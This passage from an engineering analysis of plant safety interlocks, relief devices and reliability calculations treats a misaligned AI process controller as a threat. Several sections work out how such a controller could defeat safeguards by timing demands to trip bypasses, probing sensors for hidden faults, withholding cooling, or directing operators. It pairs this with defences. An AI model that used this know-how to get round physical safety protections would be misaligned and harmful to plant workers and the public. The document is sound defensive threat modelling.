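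One of the review's examples closely resembles the gas vessel. A drum separates liquid from fuel gas, and a control valve on the gas outlet regulates the pressure. An attacker who takes over the control system can close that valve, disable the high-pressure alarm and freeze the display at its last normal reading. But the drum has a mechanical relief valve, so the review classes the accident as one that a cyberattack cannot cause.

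*Security PHA Review*, a set of presentation slides by Marszal, outlines an attack on an oil pipeline pumping station. The intruder overrides the high-pressure shutdown, the pressure reading and the alarms, then closes a valve downstream and waits for the pipe to burst. All the original safeguards run on computers. Marszal's suggested remedies include a relief line back to the inlet, a motor overload relay, and pipe strong enough to withstand the highest pressure the pump can develop. Of these three, only the stronger pipe works without a device having to operate.

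Where a mechanical device won't fit, the reviewers can duplicate a programmable safety function in simple electronics. For a reactor that must release pressure when it gets too hot, they split the current signal from the temperature transmitter and feed one branch to a relay. When the current reaches a set level, the relay cuts power to the solenoid valve, and the depressuring valve opens even if an attacker has altered the program in the safety controller.

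Marszal and McGlone claim that if a plant passes the review, an attacker with full access to the operator and programming terminals, and ample training on the plant, could shut the process down but could not do any physical damage. That attacker has about the same knowledge and access as a planning controller, so if the claim is right, it largely establishes a cap on the damage such a controller can cause.

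The claim is too strong for plants that rely on devices that have to act, such as relief valves. The review checks whether an attacker can reach a safeguard but not how reliably the safeguard works, and it treats a relief valve as equal to a pipe that the pump cannot burst. If the relief valve fails as often as Lundteigen's example assumes, an attacker who drives up the pressure has a one in ten chance of overpressuring the vessel. The review also takes its list of accidents from the earlier hazard analysis, so it leaves out any accident that analysis overlooked.

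Safeguards that depend on people are another weakness. In his slides, Marszal describes a person opening a valve by hand as "not hackable yet". But an AI controller that writes instructions for the operators might ask one of them to open the valve, and the operator would have no obvious reason to refuse if the controller's earlier instructions had been sound.

Marszal and McGlone also point out that cyberattacks on industrial control systems have become more frequent but have caused little physical damage, which they attribute to mechanical safeguards. They acknowledge that at least one attack, Stuxnet, caused physical damage. Their explanation is plausible, but the damage may also have been limited because few attackers tried to wreck a plant or knew how to. Marszal heads Kenexis, which has a commercial interest in the method.

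### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, runs a wider programme based on the same idea. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* is written for engineers who design physical systems rather than for security specialists, and it applies 12 principles from a system's first concept to its retirement. The aim is to work out what a sophisticated attacker could achieve, then change the design to limit or eliminate those consequences. The laboratory's *GDO GRIP CIE Workbook* (2025) describes the first principle as identifying the functions a system must ensure and the consequences it must prevent. The second is choosing engineered controls that reduce either the ways to attack the system or the resulting damage.

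Idaho National Laboratory also offers a more intensive analysis for functions that matter to national security, described in its *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021). The laboratory's specialists and a company's own engineers assume that a skilled attacker will get in, and look for changes that limit the damage the attacker can then do. The assumption also holds for a misaligned controller, because it already has access to the system.

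Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which accompanies a database of the programme's engineered controls, describes them as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels" to guarantee that unacceptable consequences are prevented or limited. A compressor that can't exceed 12 bar comes close to such a guarantee. An algorithm that rejects large valve movements may also help, but it runs on a computer, so its value depends on whether the AI controller can alter it.

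### When the relief is too small

The calculation for the gas vessel works because the designers know where the gas comes from and how fast it can arrive. Limits are much harder to calculate for a chemical reaction that produces its own heat and gas. In December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer of a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people, injuring 32 and throwing debris up to a mile.

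The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) traced the explosion to a loss of cooling. Operators first heated sodium metal with an organic compound in a solvent, and the reaction released hydrogen and more heat. They then relied on water in a jacket around the reactor to control the temperature. The cooling system had no backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it. When cooling failed, the mixture became hot enough for the sodium to also react with the solvent, far more violently than in the first reaction.

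The reactor was rated for about 41 bar and had a 4-inch rupture disc that employees said was set to burst at about 28 bar. In the Board's laboratory tests, the second reaction raised the pressure by about 2,200 bar a minute. At that rate, the pressure would rise from 28 to 41 bar in less than half a second. The Board concluded that a relief device of any size, set at 28 bar, would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. The same 4-inch disc set at about 5 bar probably would have saved it, because the disc would have opened during the first reaction. The solvent would then have boiled off through the vent, taking heat and reactants with it.

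Employees told investigators that one of the owners had sized the disc for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. The Board found no evidence that T2 had considered a runaway reaction as a source of pressure or carried out the HAZOP a consultant had recommended. T2 also increased its batch size by a third in 2005, with no record of further analysis. The owner of the gas vessel could make a similar change by fitting a larger control valve.

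The T2 explosion was an accident, and the Board found no evidence that the control system had malfunctioned. But that system regulated the cooling water, so a controller could have started the same reaction by withholding it, and the rupture disc would have been just as ineffective.

A more recent accident, in November 2024, destroyed a reactor at a caramel food colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, even though the reactor's relief system worked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) found that a vent valve had stayed closed for 18 minutes while the control system was commanding it to open. Because the gases were trapped and steam kept heating the reactor for about the first eight minutes, the sugar inside decomposed faster and faster. The rupture disc and relief valve opened, and the pressure dipped briefly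 before rising to about 16 bar, more than three times the reactor's 5-bar rating. The reactor burst and killed two employees in a control room 40 feet away.

The relief system needed about four times its actual capacity. The Board calculated that the 4-inch disc would have been enough by itself without the relief valve behind it, which had a much narrower opening. Tests on another product in 2012 had shown a rapid rise in temperature and pressure, but the company had not investigated the cause or checked whether its other products could react the same way.

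Relief devices cap the pressure only for the events their designers considered in the hazard analysis. This limit is easy to overlook because the devices are so simple. If a controller can start a reaction that a rupture disc wasn't designed to handle, it doesn't need to interfere with the disc.

### Where the material goes

A relief valve protects a vessel by releasing its contents. Natural gas usually goes to a flare, which burns it. Some plants avoid the release with an instrumented system that shuts off the source of pressure before the relief valve has to open, but that protection again depends on sensors, logic and valves. If the relief valve opens and the material is toxic, the safety of people outside depends on whatever equipment is between the valve and the open air.

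In Bhopal, India, that equipment was not ready. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The pressure rose until the relief valve opened, and the tank did not burst. But most of its contents escaped through the vent system and drifted over the city, killing thousands of people.

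The plant had several other protections. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the liquid too cold to react quickly, but the operators had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber was meant to neutralise escaping vapour with caustic soda, but it was on standby and far too small for such a flow. The flare could not burn the gas because part of its pipework was missing. How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee, while others blamed the washing of nearby pipes.

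With the protection out of service, the size of the stock determined the scale of the disaster, whether the cause was an accident or sabotage. Kletz pointed out that methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, made in one step and used up in another, and that storing it in bulk was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used it as fast as it made it and kept only a tonne on site, no fault or saboteur could have released 40 tonnes.

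Keeping less of a raw material on site may require more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the risk onto roads and railways. A controller that schedules production could also let an intermediate build up until every tank was full, so the cap on damage has to be calculated from the tanks' capacity, not their usual contents.

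## How reliable an interlock is when demands are not random

With a 60-bar supply and the control valve fully open, the gas vessel depends on the trip and then on the relief valve, and either can fail. Premise 1 of the interlock argument, that the protection works when a demand occurs, therefore holds only with some probability. Engineers have well-tested methods for calculating that probability, but most of these methods assume that demands arrive at random times, and a controller may be able to choose when to cause one.

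### Why the layers multiply

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the frequency of each cause, or initiating event, by the failure probabilities of the layers that apply to it. Suppose a blockage downstream of the vessel stops gas from leaving once in ten years. The basic process control system (BPCS) should respond by closing the control valve, so the analyst credits it with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. If the trip has a PFD of 0.01 and the relief valve 0.1, the result is:

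0.1 per year × 0.1 (BPCS) × 0.01 (trip) × 0.1 (relief valve) = 0.00001 per year

The vessel would go over pressure once in 100,000 years. The 0.1 for the BPCS is the most credit that IEC 61511 allows because, as Lundteigen explains, nobody can claim that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the weakest function that qualifies for a safety integrity level (SIL). That credit assumes the controller tries to close the valve. A planning controller might leave the valve open during a blockage, in which case the correct entry is 1 and the frequency rises to once in 10,000 years.

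*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) sets out the probability theory behind the method. If the chance p that all the layers have failed is the same for every initiating event, the expected number of accidents in a year is p times the expected number of initiating events, whether the events are evenly spread or come in bursts. The paper assumes no particular pattern of events because cyberattacks do not follow the one that reliability engineers normally use for equipment faults.

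Irregular demands alone are therefore no problem for LOPA. But the chance p has to be the same whenever an event happens, and p equals the product of the PFDs only if the layers fail independently. Tantawy and colleagues suspect that industry adopted LOPA so widely largely because assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple. They point out that a data link between the control and safety systems can break this assumption. A controller that chooses when to cause an event breaks the assumption that p is constant, even if the layers are fully independent.

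### Where the PFD comes from

If a safety function's own diagnostics detect a fault, technicians can usually repair it within hours. Most of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) comes from dangerous undetected failures, which are faults that nobody notices, such as a seized shutdown valve. Let λ be the rate at which these failures occur and T the time between proof tests.

If λ is constant, the chance that the trip has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. The PFD is its average over the interval:

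PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Put another way, a failure happens on average halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half an interval.

Suppose the vessel's trip has a λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one dangerous undetected failure every 57 years, and technicians test it once a year (8,760 hours). Then λT is 0.0175 and the PFD is 0.0088, just inside the SIL 2 band. This failure rate is slightly optimistic for a complete trip. Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis* uses example rates of 1×10⁻⁶ per hour for a sensor, 1×10⁻⁷ for a logic solver and 3×10⁻⁶ for a valve. A trip with one of each would have a PFD of 0.018, which is only SIL 1, and the valve would account for nearly three-quarters of it.

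The derivation also assumes that each test finds every fault. Lundteigen explains why real tests do not. A test that closes a valve does not show whether the closed valve leaks, which takes a separate test. Plants also cannot easily rehearse a simultaneous shutdown of everything, so they may never find out whether a shared air or hydraulic supply can drive all the valves at once. If a test reveals 90% of dangerous faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the PFD becomes:

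0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.017

The test misses a tenth of the faults. These contribute more than half of the total, and the trip drops to SIL 1. Some of them appear only under unusual loads, which a controller could create by upsetting many parts of a plant at once.

### More demands raise the accident rate only up to a limit

Multiplying the number of demands by the PFD estimates accidents well when demands are rare, but overestimates them when demands are frequent. With weekly demands, it gives 52 × 0.0088, or 0.46 accidents a year, even though the trip fails only once in 57 years. Each hidden failure can cause only one accident, because the accident reveals the failure and people then repair the trip. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* therefore restricts the PFD formula to functions that face at most one demand a year and at most two per proof-test interval.

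A better formula follows from considering one test interval. Suppose that demands arrive at random, on average D times a year, and that the trip fails at time t after a test. There is then a period of T − t before the next test, and the chance of at least one demand during it is 1 − e^(−D(T−t)). Failures can occur at any time in the interval at rate λ, so the expected number of accidents per interval is:

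∫₀ᵀ λ[1 − e^(−D(T−t))] dt = λ[T − (1 − e^(−DT))/D]

Dividing by T gives the accident rate:

accident rate = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

When demands are rare, the square bracket is close to DT/2, so the accident rate is about D × λT/2, the same as the simple product. When demands are very frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident rate approaches λ. The table applies the formula to the vessel's trip, using a λ of 0.0175 per year and not yet counting the relief valve.

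| Demands on the trip | Simple product (D × PFD), per year | Accident rate, per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.00088 | 0.00085 | 1,180 years |
| One a year | 0.0088 | 0.0064 | 155 years |
| One a month | 0.11 | 0.016 | 62 years |
| One a week | 0.46 | 0.017 | 58 years |
| No limit on demands | No limit | 0.0175 | 57 years |

Raising the demand rate from one in ten years to one a week multiplies the demands by 520 but the accidents by only about 20. This partly supports the interlock argument. A controller that keeps driving the pressure to the trip point, regardless of the trip's condition, cannot cause accidents more often than the trip breaks down. Each demand that the trip handles also tests it, and the owner would soon notice if the plant shut down every week.

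In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Tveit (2015) derives the same two limits for a single safety channel and simulates what happens between them. The simulation assumes one failure a year, ten tests a year and a plant that is shut down during repairs. With ten demands a year, it gave 0.356 accidents a year, compared with 0.368 from the formula. With 100 demands, the figures are 0.890 and 0.900. The formula is slightly high because it ignores that a failed channel cannot fail again until it is repaired, which matters much less for a trip that fails once in 57 years.

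The official boundary between low and high demand, one demand a year, has no special significance in this calculation. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary and derives a PFD that depends on the demand rate, treating each demand as a test. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) studied a two-channel system and found that the standard low-demand formulas become far too pessimistic as demands become more frequent. The high-demand formulas can be too optimistic in the same range, which is the more dangerous error.

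The limit of one accident in 57 years also depends on λ staying constant. A shutdown valve that closes against full flow every week may wear out faster than one that closes once a year. If so, the controller raises λ as well as D. The limit applies to one vessel, and 57 similar vessels would together have about one such accident a year.

### Two trips that fail together

The owner of the vessel might add a second, identical trip, so that either one can stop the gas. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and its average over the test interval is:

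PFD = (λT)²/3 = 0.0001

The pair would be 86 times as reliable as one trip. In practice, a batch of bad valve grease, a technician who miscalibrates both transmitters or a plugged pipe that serves both can disable the two trips together. The usual way to include these common-cause failures is the beta factor, β, the share of a device's failures that also affect its partner. The pair's PFD is then approximately:

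PFD = [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

With a β of 5%, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.00044. The pair is then only about 17 times less likely to fail on demand than a single trip, and common causes account for more than 80% of its remaining PFD. Adding more copies barely helps, because the second term does not shrink. In Lundteigen's figures for devices with half this failure rate and the same β, the PFD is 0.000219 with either three or four devices in parallel.

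β is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as typical for hidden dangerous failures, and reproduces estimates by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, from a 2009 draft of a reliability data handbook. SINTEF combined reviews of operating experience with expert judgement and estimated β at 3% for hardwired safety logic, 5% for programmable safety systems and shutdown valves, 6% for process transmitters, and 10% for two pilot valves that act on the same main valve.

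Engineers can also estimate β from the design. *SINTEF's Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers methods for finding plant-specific values. Lundteigen adapts a checklist from a machinery standard, with points for precautions such as separate cables, different measuring principles and trained designers. In Lundteigen's example, a score of 77 out of 100 corresponds to a β of 2%. Devices that really differ score better on such a checklist, which is a good reason to make the second trip unlike the first.

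But β describes how often a shared cause arises by accident. Suppose both pressure transmitters connect to the vessel through thin tubes in which liquid can freeze, and the controller can make that part of the plant very cold. It could then block both tubes deliberately. The owner could not use the 5% to estimate how often this might happen, but heating the tubes would help prevent both accidental and deliberate freezing.

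### Results from Norwegian offshore tests

The most useful public source for the failure rates in these calculations is RNNP, a yearly survey by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. Every company that operates production facilities on the Norwegian continental shelf reports how many of its routine tests of safety equipment ended in failure. Havtil calculates the share of failures at each facility and averages these shares, so a small platform counts as much as a large one. It compares the average with an industry norm for each type of equipment.

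| Equipment | Facilities testing in 2025 | Average tests per facility | Failures in 2025 | Long-term average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown valve on a riser | 70 | 19 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Blowdown valve | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Deluge valve | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Relief valve | 71 | 71 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Gas detector | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
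| Fire detector | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |

A riser is a pipe that brings oil or gas up from the seabed, and its valve does a similar job to the shutdown valve on the vessel. A blowdown valve sends gas to the flare in an emergency, and a deluge valve releases firefighting water. Riser, blowdown and deluge valves all missed their norms in 2025, while the detectors were comfortably within theirs. This fits the general view that the moving parts of a safety function are its weakest.

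If faults appear evenly over time, these percentages are twice the PFD, because a test at the end of an interval finds a failed device with probability λT, while the PFD is the average over the interval, λT/2. A 1.6% failure rate in tests would then mean that a riser valve is out of order about 0.8% of the time, close to the 0.88% assumed for the vessel's whole trip. That assumption is therefore realistic for a valve alone but somewhat optimistic once the transmitter and logic solver are included. The relief valves failed considerably less often than the one time in ten that Lundteigen's tank example allows.

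The survey has weaknesses as evidence. At a facility with 19 tests, one failure is a 5% failure rate, so whether it meets a 1% norm in any one year is partly luck. The long-term figures are more informative, and in them 33 facilities had failure rates above the norm for riser valves and 43 for blowdown valves. The companies also test their own equipment at times they choose, under conditions that may be easier than a real emergency. Havtil suggests that recent improvements may reflect greater awareness and better testing.

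Late maintenance also makes the calculated PFD too low. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities, measured in hours, nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and that several facilities had not done safety-critical work on schedule. The PFD is proportional to the time between tests, so a trip that technicians test after two years instead of one is out of order twice as much of the time on average.

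### The switch at Buncefield

Some failures come from the way people install and test equipment, and component failure rates don't include them. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. At about three in the morning the tank's level gauge stuck. The control room screen kept showing the tank as about two-thirds full, and the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound.

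The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have raised an alarm and stopped the inflow whatever the gauge read, but it did not work. Petrol overflowed, a cloud of vapour spread across and beyond the site, and shortly after six o'clock the cloud exploded. The explosion and fire injured 43 people and destroyed much of the depot. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were almost empty.

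Investigators found that the switch had a test lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a position in which the switch no longer responded to a rising level. The people responsible for the switch had not understood what the padlock was for, and nobody had fitted it.

The switch at Buncefield was separate from the gauge, and a LOPA would have multiplied their failure probabilities. But the formula λT/2 assumes that the switch works at the start of each interval, and the installers and technicians could leave it disabled when they finished. Its PFD that night was 1 because it had been left disabled, which nobody could have predicted from data on worn-out switches.

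The demands were also far more frequent than a designer would have expected. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. Most of these faults did not lead to a demand on the switch, because somebody noticed or the tank was not close to full. But each one left the tank dependent on the operators and on a switch that may already have been inoperable. No one at Buncefield wanted the tank to overflow, so the case is not direct evidence about misaligned controllers. It does show that a separate safeguard can be inoperable for a long time without anyone at the site knowing.

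### A controller that can choose its moment

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* defines the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as an average over the test interval. At any given moment the trip either works or does not, so this average describes the risk only if demands are no more likely when the trip is not working than when it is.

This condition can be written exactly. Let u be 1 when the trip cannot act and 0 when it can, and let a be the rate at which demands occur at a given time. The trip then misses demands at a yearly rate equal to the average of a × u:

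average of (a × u) = (average of a) × (average of u) + covariance of a and u

The covariance measures how much demands tend to coincide with times when the trip is unavailable. The ordinary calculation leaves it out and keeps only the first term. This is correct for the faulty controller, which opens the valve at random. But if a controller waits until the trip is unavailable before opening the valve, the covariance can be much larger than the first term.

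Suppose the yearly proof test bypasses the trip for eight hours. That is 0.09% of a year, so the bypass adds about 0.0009 to the average unavailability of 0.0088. Engineers often keep this contribution separate. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* measures known downtime from repairs or planned tests separately from the PFD for hidden failures. In lecture slides, Lundteigen (2007) asks why anyone trying to meet a PFD requirement should deliberately leave contributions out of the estimate.

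Leaving out the eight hours makes little difference when demands are random, but a controller that plans may time its demands to fall only within those hours. The table compares three ways of timing a single demand on the vessel's trip.

| When the controller opens the valve | Chance that the trip does not act |
|---|---|
| At a random time | 0.0088 |
| Just before the yearly proof test | 0.0174 |
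| During a bypass | 1 |

Knowing the test calendar at most doubles the controller's chance of defeating the trip with a given demand, because a hidden failure is twice as likely just before the test as on average. Even so, one well-timed demand a year would defeat the trip about as often as weekly demands at random times, and would be much less conspicuous than 52 shutdowns. Knowing when the trip is bypassed helps far more, even if only a technician is allowed to set the bypass. The controller then does not have to wait 57 years for a component to break, and only the relief valve and any precautions the site has taken for the test still protect the vessel. If the relief valve fails once in ten demands, a controller that made one attempt during each yearly test would overpressure the vessel about once in ten years.

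How much a controller can exploit depends on what it can observe. A bypass is usually the easiest condition to detect, because the control room has to know about it. The controller may also have access to work orders, shift logs or messages in which a technician asks permission to begin. Faults that the equipment diagnoses itself are visible too, because the control room also has to know about them. Lundteigen notes, for example, that a broken transmitter cable shows up if the system monitors the cable.

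Less obviously, a controller may be able to detect transmitter faults that the safety system cannot. Lundteigen's failure analysis of a pressure transmitter classes incorrect calibration and a plugged tube as hidden faults. But according to Tantawy and colleagues, many plants have a link over which the control and safety systems exchange measurements, and a controller that receives both pressure readings can compare them. It could also move the pressure between 9.5 and 10.5 bar, which would look like ordinary regulation, and check whether the safety transmitter's reading follows. If that reading stays at 10, the controller has found out before the technicians that the trip cannot respond to the actual pressure. The owner can use the same comparison by having a separate program raise an alarm when the readings differ, so that technicians can repair the fault.

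Other faults stay hidden from the controller too. A seized shutdown valve looks the same as a healthy one while both are open, and pressure readings don't show that a relief valve's spring has stuck. A missing padlock like the one at Buncefield produces no signal. A partial stroke test, which typically moves the shutdown valve through about a fifth of its travel while the plant keeps running, gives some information about the valve's condition, so access to the results could help a controller as well as the maintenance staff. Without such information, the controller would have to cause a demand without knowing whether the trip would work. If it did, production would stop, people might start asking what caused the trip, and the controller would have learned only that the trip was healthy.

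A site can remove most of the controller's advantage from timing by changing the order of work. Before technicians inhibit the trip, they can take the control valve away from the controller and fix it at a small opening, or close a hand valve in the feed line. The controller then cannot create the demand while the trip is unavailable. This rule can go in the safety requirements specification, which under IEC 61511 must state how the site will handle bypasses. According to Lundteigen, the specification must also state the assumed sources of demand and how often they will occur. The owner has no data for estimating how often a misaligned controller would create a demand, so a rule that prevents the demand is more useful than an estimate of its frequency.

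The rule is easier to follow for planned tests than for repairs, because a transmitter can fail at any hour and the site may want to keep producing until a technician has replaced it. In Tveit's simulation with 1,000 demands a year, a plant that stopped for repairs had about one accident a year, equal to the channel's failure rate. A plant that kept running during repairs had six, even though repairs took less than two days on average.

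## Whether the safety system is separate from the controller

A controller that waits for a bypass depends on a technician to disable the trip. If the controller could reach the safety system, it could disable the trip itself at any time, without waiting for a scheduled test. Premise 2 of the interlock argument, that the protection is separate from the controller, rules this out.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this premise. Let q be the chance that whatever makes the controller open the valve has also disabled the trip. The chance that the trip does not act is then:

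q + (1 − q) × PFD

The vessel's trip misses 0.88% of demands if q is zero and 1.9% if q is 1%. Fitting a much better trip, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0001, only reduces the 1.9% to 1.01%, because better components don't remove the shared weakness. Nobody has data for estimating q for a misaligned controller, so the owner has to find out what the controller and the trip share and remove as much of it as possible.

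### Four kinds of separation

The controller and the trip can share field equipment, logic hardware, networks and engineering tools, or the people and assumptions behind the design.

Field equipment means the sensors and final elements. If one pressure transmitter serves both the control loop and the trip, a drifting reading gives both the same wrong value. IEC 61511 does not allow a device to serve both purposes if its failure would cause a demand on the safety function it belongs to, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Guidance to the standard's first edition (IEC, 2003) similarly allowed an alarm to count as reducing demands on the safety instrumented system (SIS) only if the alarm's sensor was not part of the SIS and did not serve a control loop whose failure would cause the demand.

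Safety functions share final elements with each other more often. In a furnace, for example, low fuel pressure, high fuel pressure and low air flow may all close the same fuel valve. Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast that IEC 61511 accepts this if the valve meets the highest safety integrity level (SIL) of the functions that use it.

For logic hardware, IEC 61508 lets the owner either make the control system meet the standard's requirements for safety systems or keep it separate from and independent of those systems. IEC 61511 offers a similar choice, and Marszal sees virtually no reason to take the first option, because the site would need formal approval and paperwork for every setpoint change.

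IEC 61511 also qualifies its separation requirement. The SIS has to be separate and independent only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised", and a note allows the SIS and the control system to exchange operating information. Marszal calls this "backpedaling". The SIS may also run functions unrelated to tripping, such as an alarm that compares a valve's position with its command. If a fault in such a function could stop a safety function, it has to meet the safety function's SIL.

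Networks and engineering tools matter because engineers program a logic solver from a workstation, a computer that runs the manufacturer's software. Anyone who controls the workstation may be able to change the trip's setpoint without touching the transmitter or the valve. The security risk assessment in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 is meant to find such routes. According to Kenexis, it has to describe the devices it covers, including the SIS and equipment connected to it, consider how likely an attack is, look at every phase from design to maintenance, and decide what further protection the SIS needs. But the standard does not prescribe a network layout, so two plants can both comply while differing greatly in how easily someone could reach their trips.

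The people and assumptions behind a safety system are the hardest things to separate from those behind the controller. IEC 61508's conditions for treating protective systems as independent cover shared operating, maintenance and test procedures as well as shared parts. IEC 61511 requires at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team to help assess the finished safety system.

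Two teams working separately can still make the same mistake if they use the same specification. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) observes that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, not in the code. If the specification rates a gas vessel at 16 bar, but corrosion has reduced its strength to 13 bar, both the controller and the trip will treat 13.5 bar as safe, even though both are working as specified. An owner who has the same language model draft the control program and the trip logic creates a similar weakness, even if the two programs run on separate hardware.

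### What programmable protection gained and what it shares

Relays made some of this separation easy, because nobody could reprogram a relay over a network. Plants gave up that protection partly because programmable safety controllers can test themselves for faults. If the self-tests reveal 90% of otherwise hidden faults within hours, the rate of hidden failures in the logic falls to a tenth, and so does their contribution to the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

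Programmable systems also reduce false trips. Suppose a single channel wrongly signals a shutdown once in ten years, and technicians replace a faulty channel within a day. A system with three channels can be set to stop the plant only when two of them signal a shutdown. A false trip then happens only if one of the three fails and one of the other two fails before technicians finish the repair. If s is the false-trip rate of one channel and R is the repair time in years, the rate for the whole system is about 3s × 2sR, or 6s²R.

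| Channels needed to stop the plant | False trips per year | One false trip in |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Two of three | 0.00016 | 6,100 years |

A shared cause would lower the last figure. If 5% of a channel's false trips also affect its partners, the system wrongly stops the plant about once in 200 years. That is still a large improvement, and it helps safety as well as production, because restarting a plant is hazardous and frequent false trips tempt operators to bypass the function. Engineers can wire relays to vote the same way, but a programmable system can also report which channel disagrees, which makes the one-day repair realistic.

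These figures leave out a drawback of self-diagnosis. *Safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that self-tests can interfere with the safety function if both run on the same processor. In that case, inspectors should not assume that the benefit outweighs the added complexity. It is also hard to establish how many faults the tests find.

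The gain for the vessel's trip as a whole is modest, because the logic solver contributes only about 2% of a simple trip's hidden failures in Lundteigen's example failure rates. Random failures in the logic solver are a minor concern, but it is also the part of the trip that someone can reprogram. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Computer Security Aspects of Design for Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2020), people once considered nuclear plants' instrumentation and control systems invulnerable or resilient to cyberattack because they were hardwired, segregated and isolated from outside networks. Digital systems that engineers can reprogram and connect extensively have since replaced them.

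How much a programmable trip shares with the normal control system depends on how the owner buys and connects the two. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, distinguishes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Logic solvers | Connection between control and safety | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate | None | Separate |
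| Interfaced | Separate | Simple data link | Separate |
| Integrated | Separate | Common network | Separate or shared |
| Common | One for both | Inside the same controller | Usually shared |

In 2017 the association already described air gaps as a legacy concept and integrated systems as increasingly prevalent, while common systems were still rare. One advantage of an integrated system is that its manufacturer knows both halves and can deliberately give them different hardware and software, whereas a buyer who chooses two suppliers can only hope that their products differ. The controllers can still stand in separate cabinets, so one fire will not necessarily destroy both.

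The 61508 Association says that integrating control and safety systems increases security risks, and that a shared workstation is a challenge when the two are meant to be in separate security zones. One company often engineers both, so the association recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. It also notes that engineers change control programs far more often than safety programs. In a common system, each change to a control program affects a machine that also runs the safety trips.

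All four arrangements come with third-party certification to IEC 61508, so the owner cannot tell from a certificate which of them a plant has, or whether a command from the controller could reach the trip.

ONR says inspectors should normally credit a safety system that shares components with another system with a PFD of no better than about 0.1. If the safety system is part of the control system whose failure starts the accident, it gets no credit unless the operator can show that the connection cannot stop the safety system from working. In Lundteigen's tank example, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100 to meet the target of one overpressure in 1,000 years. A PFD of 0.1 reduces the risk only by a factor of ten, which gives one overpressure in 100 years, and no credit gives one in ten years. A misaligned controller is the failure that starts the accident, so ONR's stricter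 rule is appropriate for any part of the protection that the controller can alter.

### Two radiotherapy machines with related software

The Therac-25 accidents come close to a natural experiment on separate interlocks. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a metal target. If that beam came on without the target in place, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

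AECL's earlier Therac-20 offered the same two kinds of treatment as the Therac-25. It had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. Its computer only added convenience to hardware that could work alone. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL gave the Therac-25's software more of the responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all of the earlier hardware protection. It also reused some of the older machines' software.

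AECL analysed the new machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures could combine to cause an accident. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4×10⁻⁹ to the computer selecting the wrong treatment mode, without justifying either number.

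Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of the patients died. Only eleven machines were in use. In November 1985, after the second accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked the manufacturer, AECL, for additional hardware interlocks. The other four accidents happened after that request. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. Less than a month later, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose.

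The Therac-20 turned out to have related software errors, which nobody had recognised because its hardware interlocks had prevented injuries. Leveson (2017) states in *The Therac-25* that the flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 were not dangerous on the Therac-20 because of its hardware. The machines differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not a controlled test, but it is unusually direct evidence that separate protection can make faulty control software harmless.

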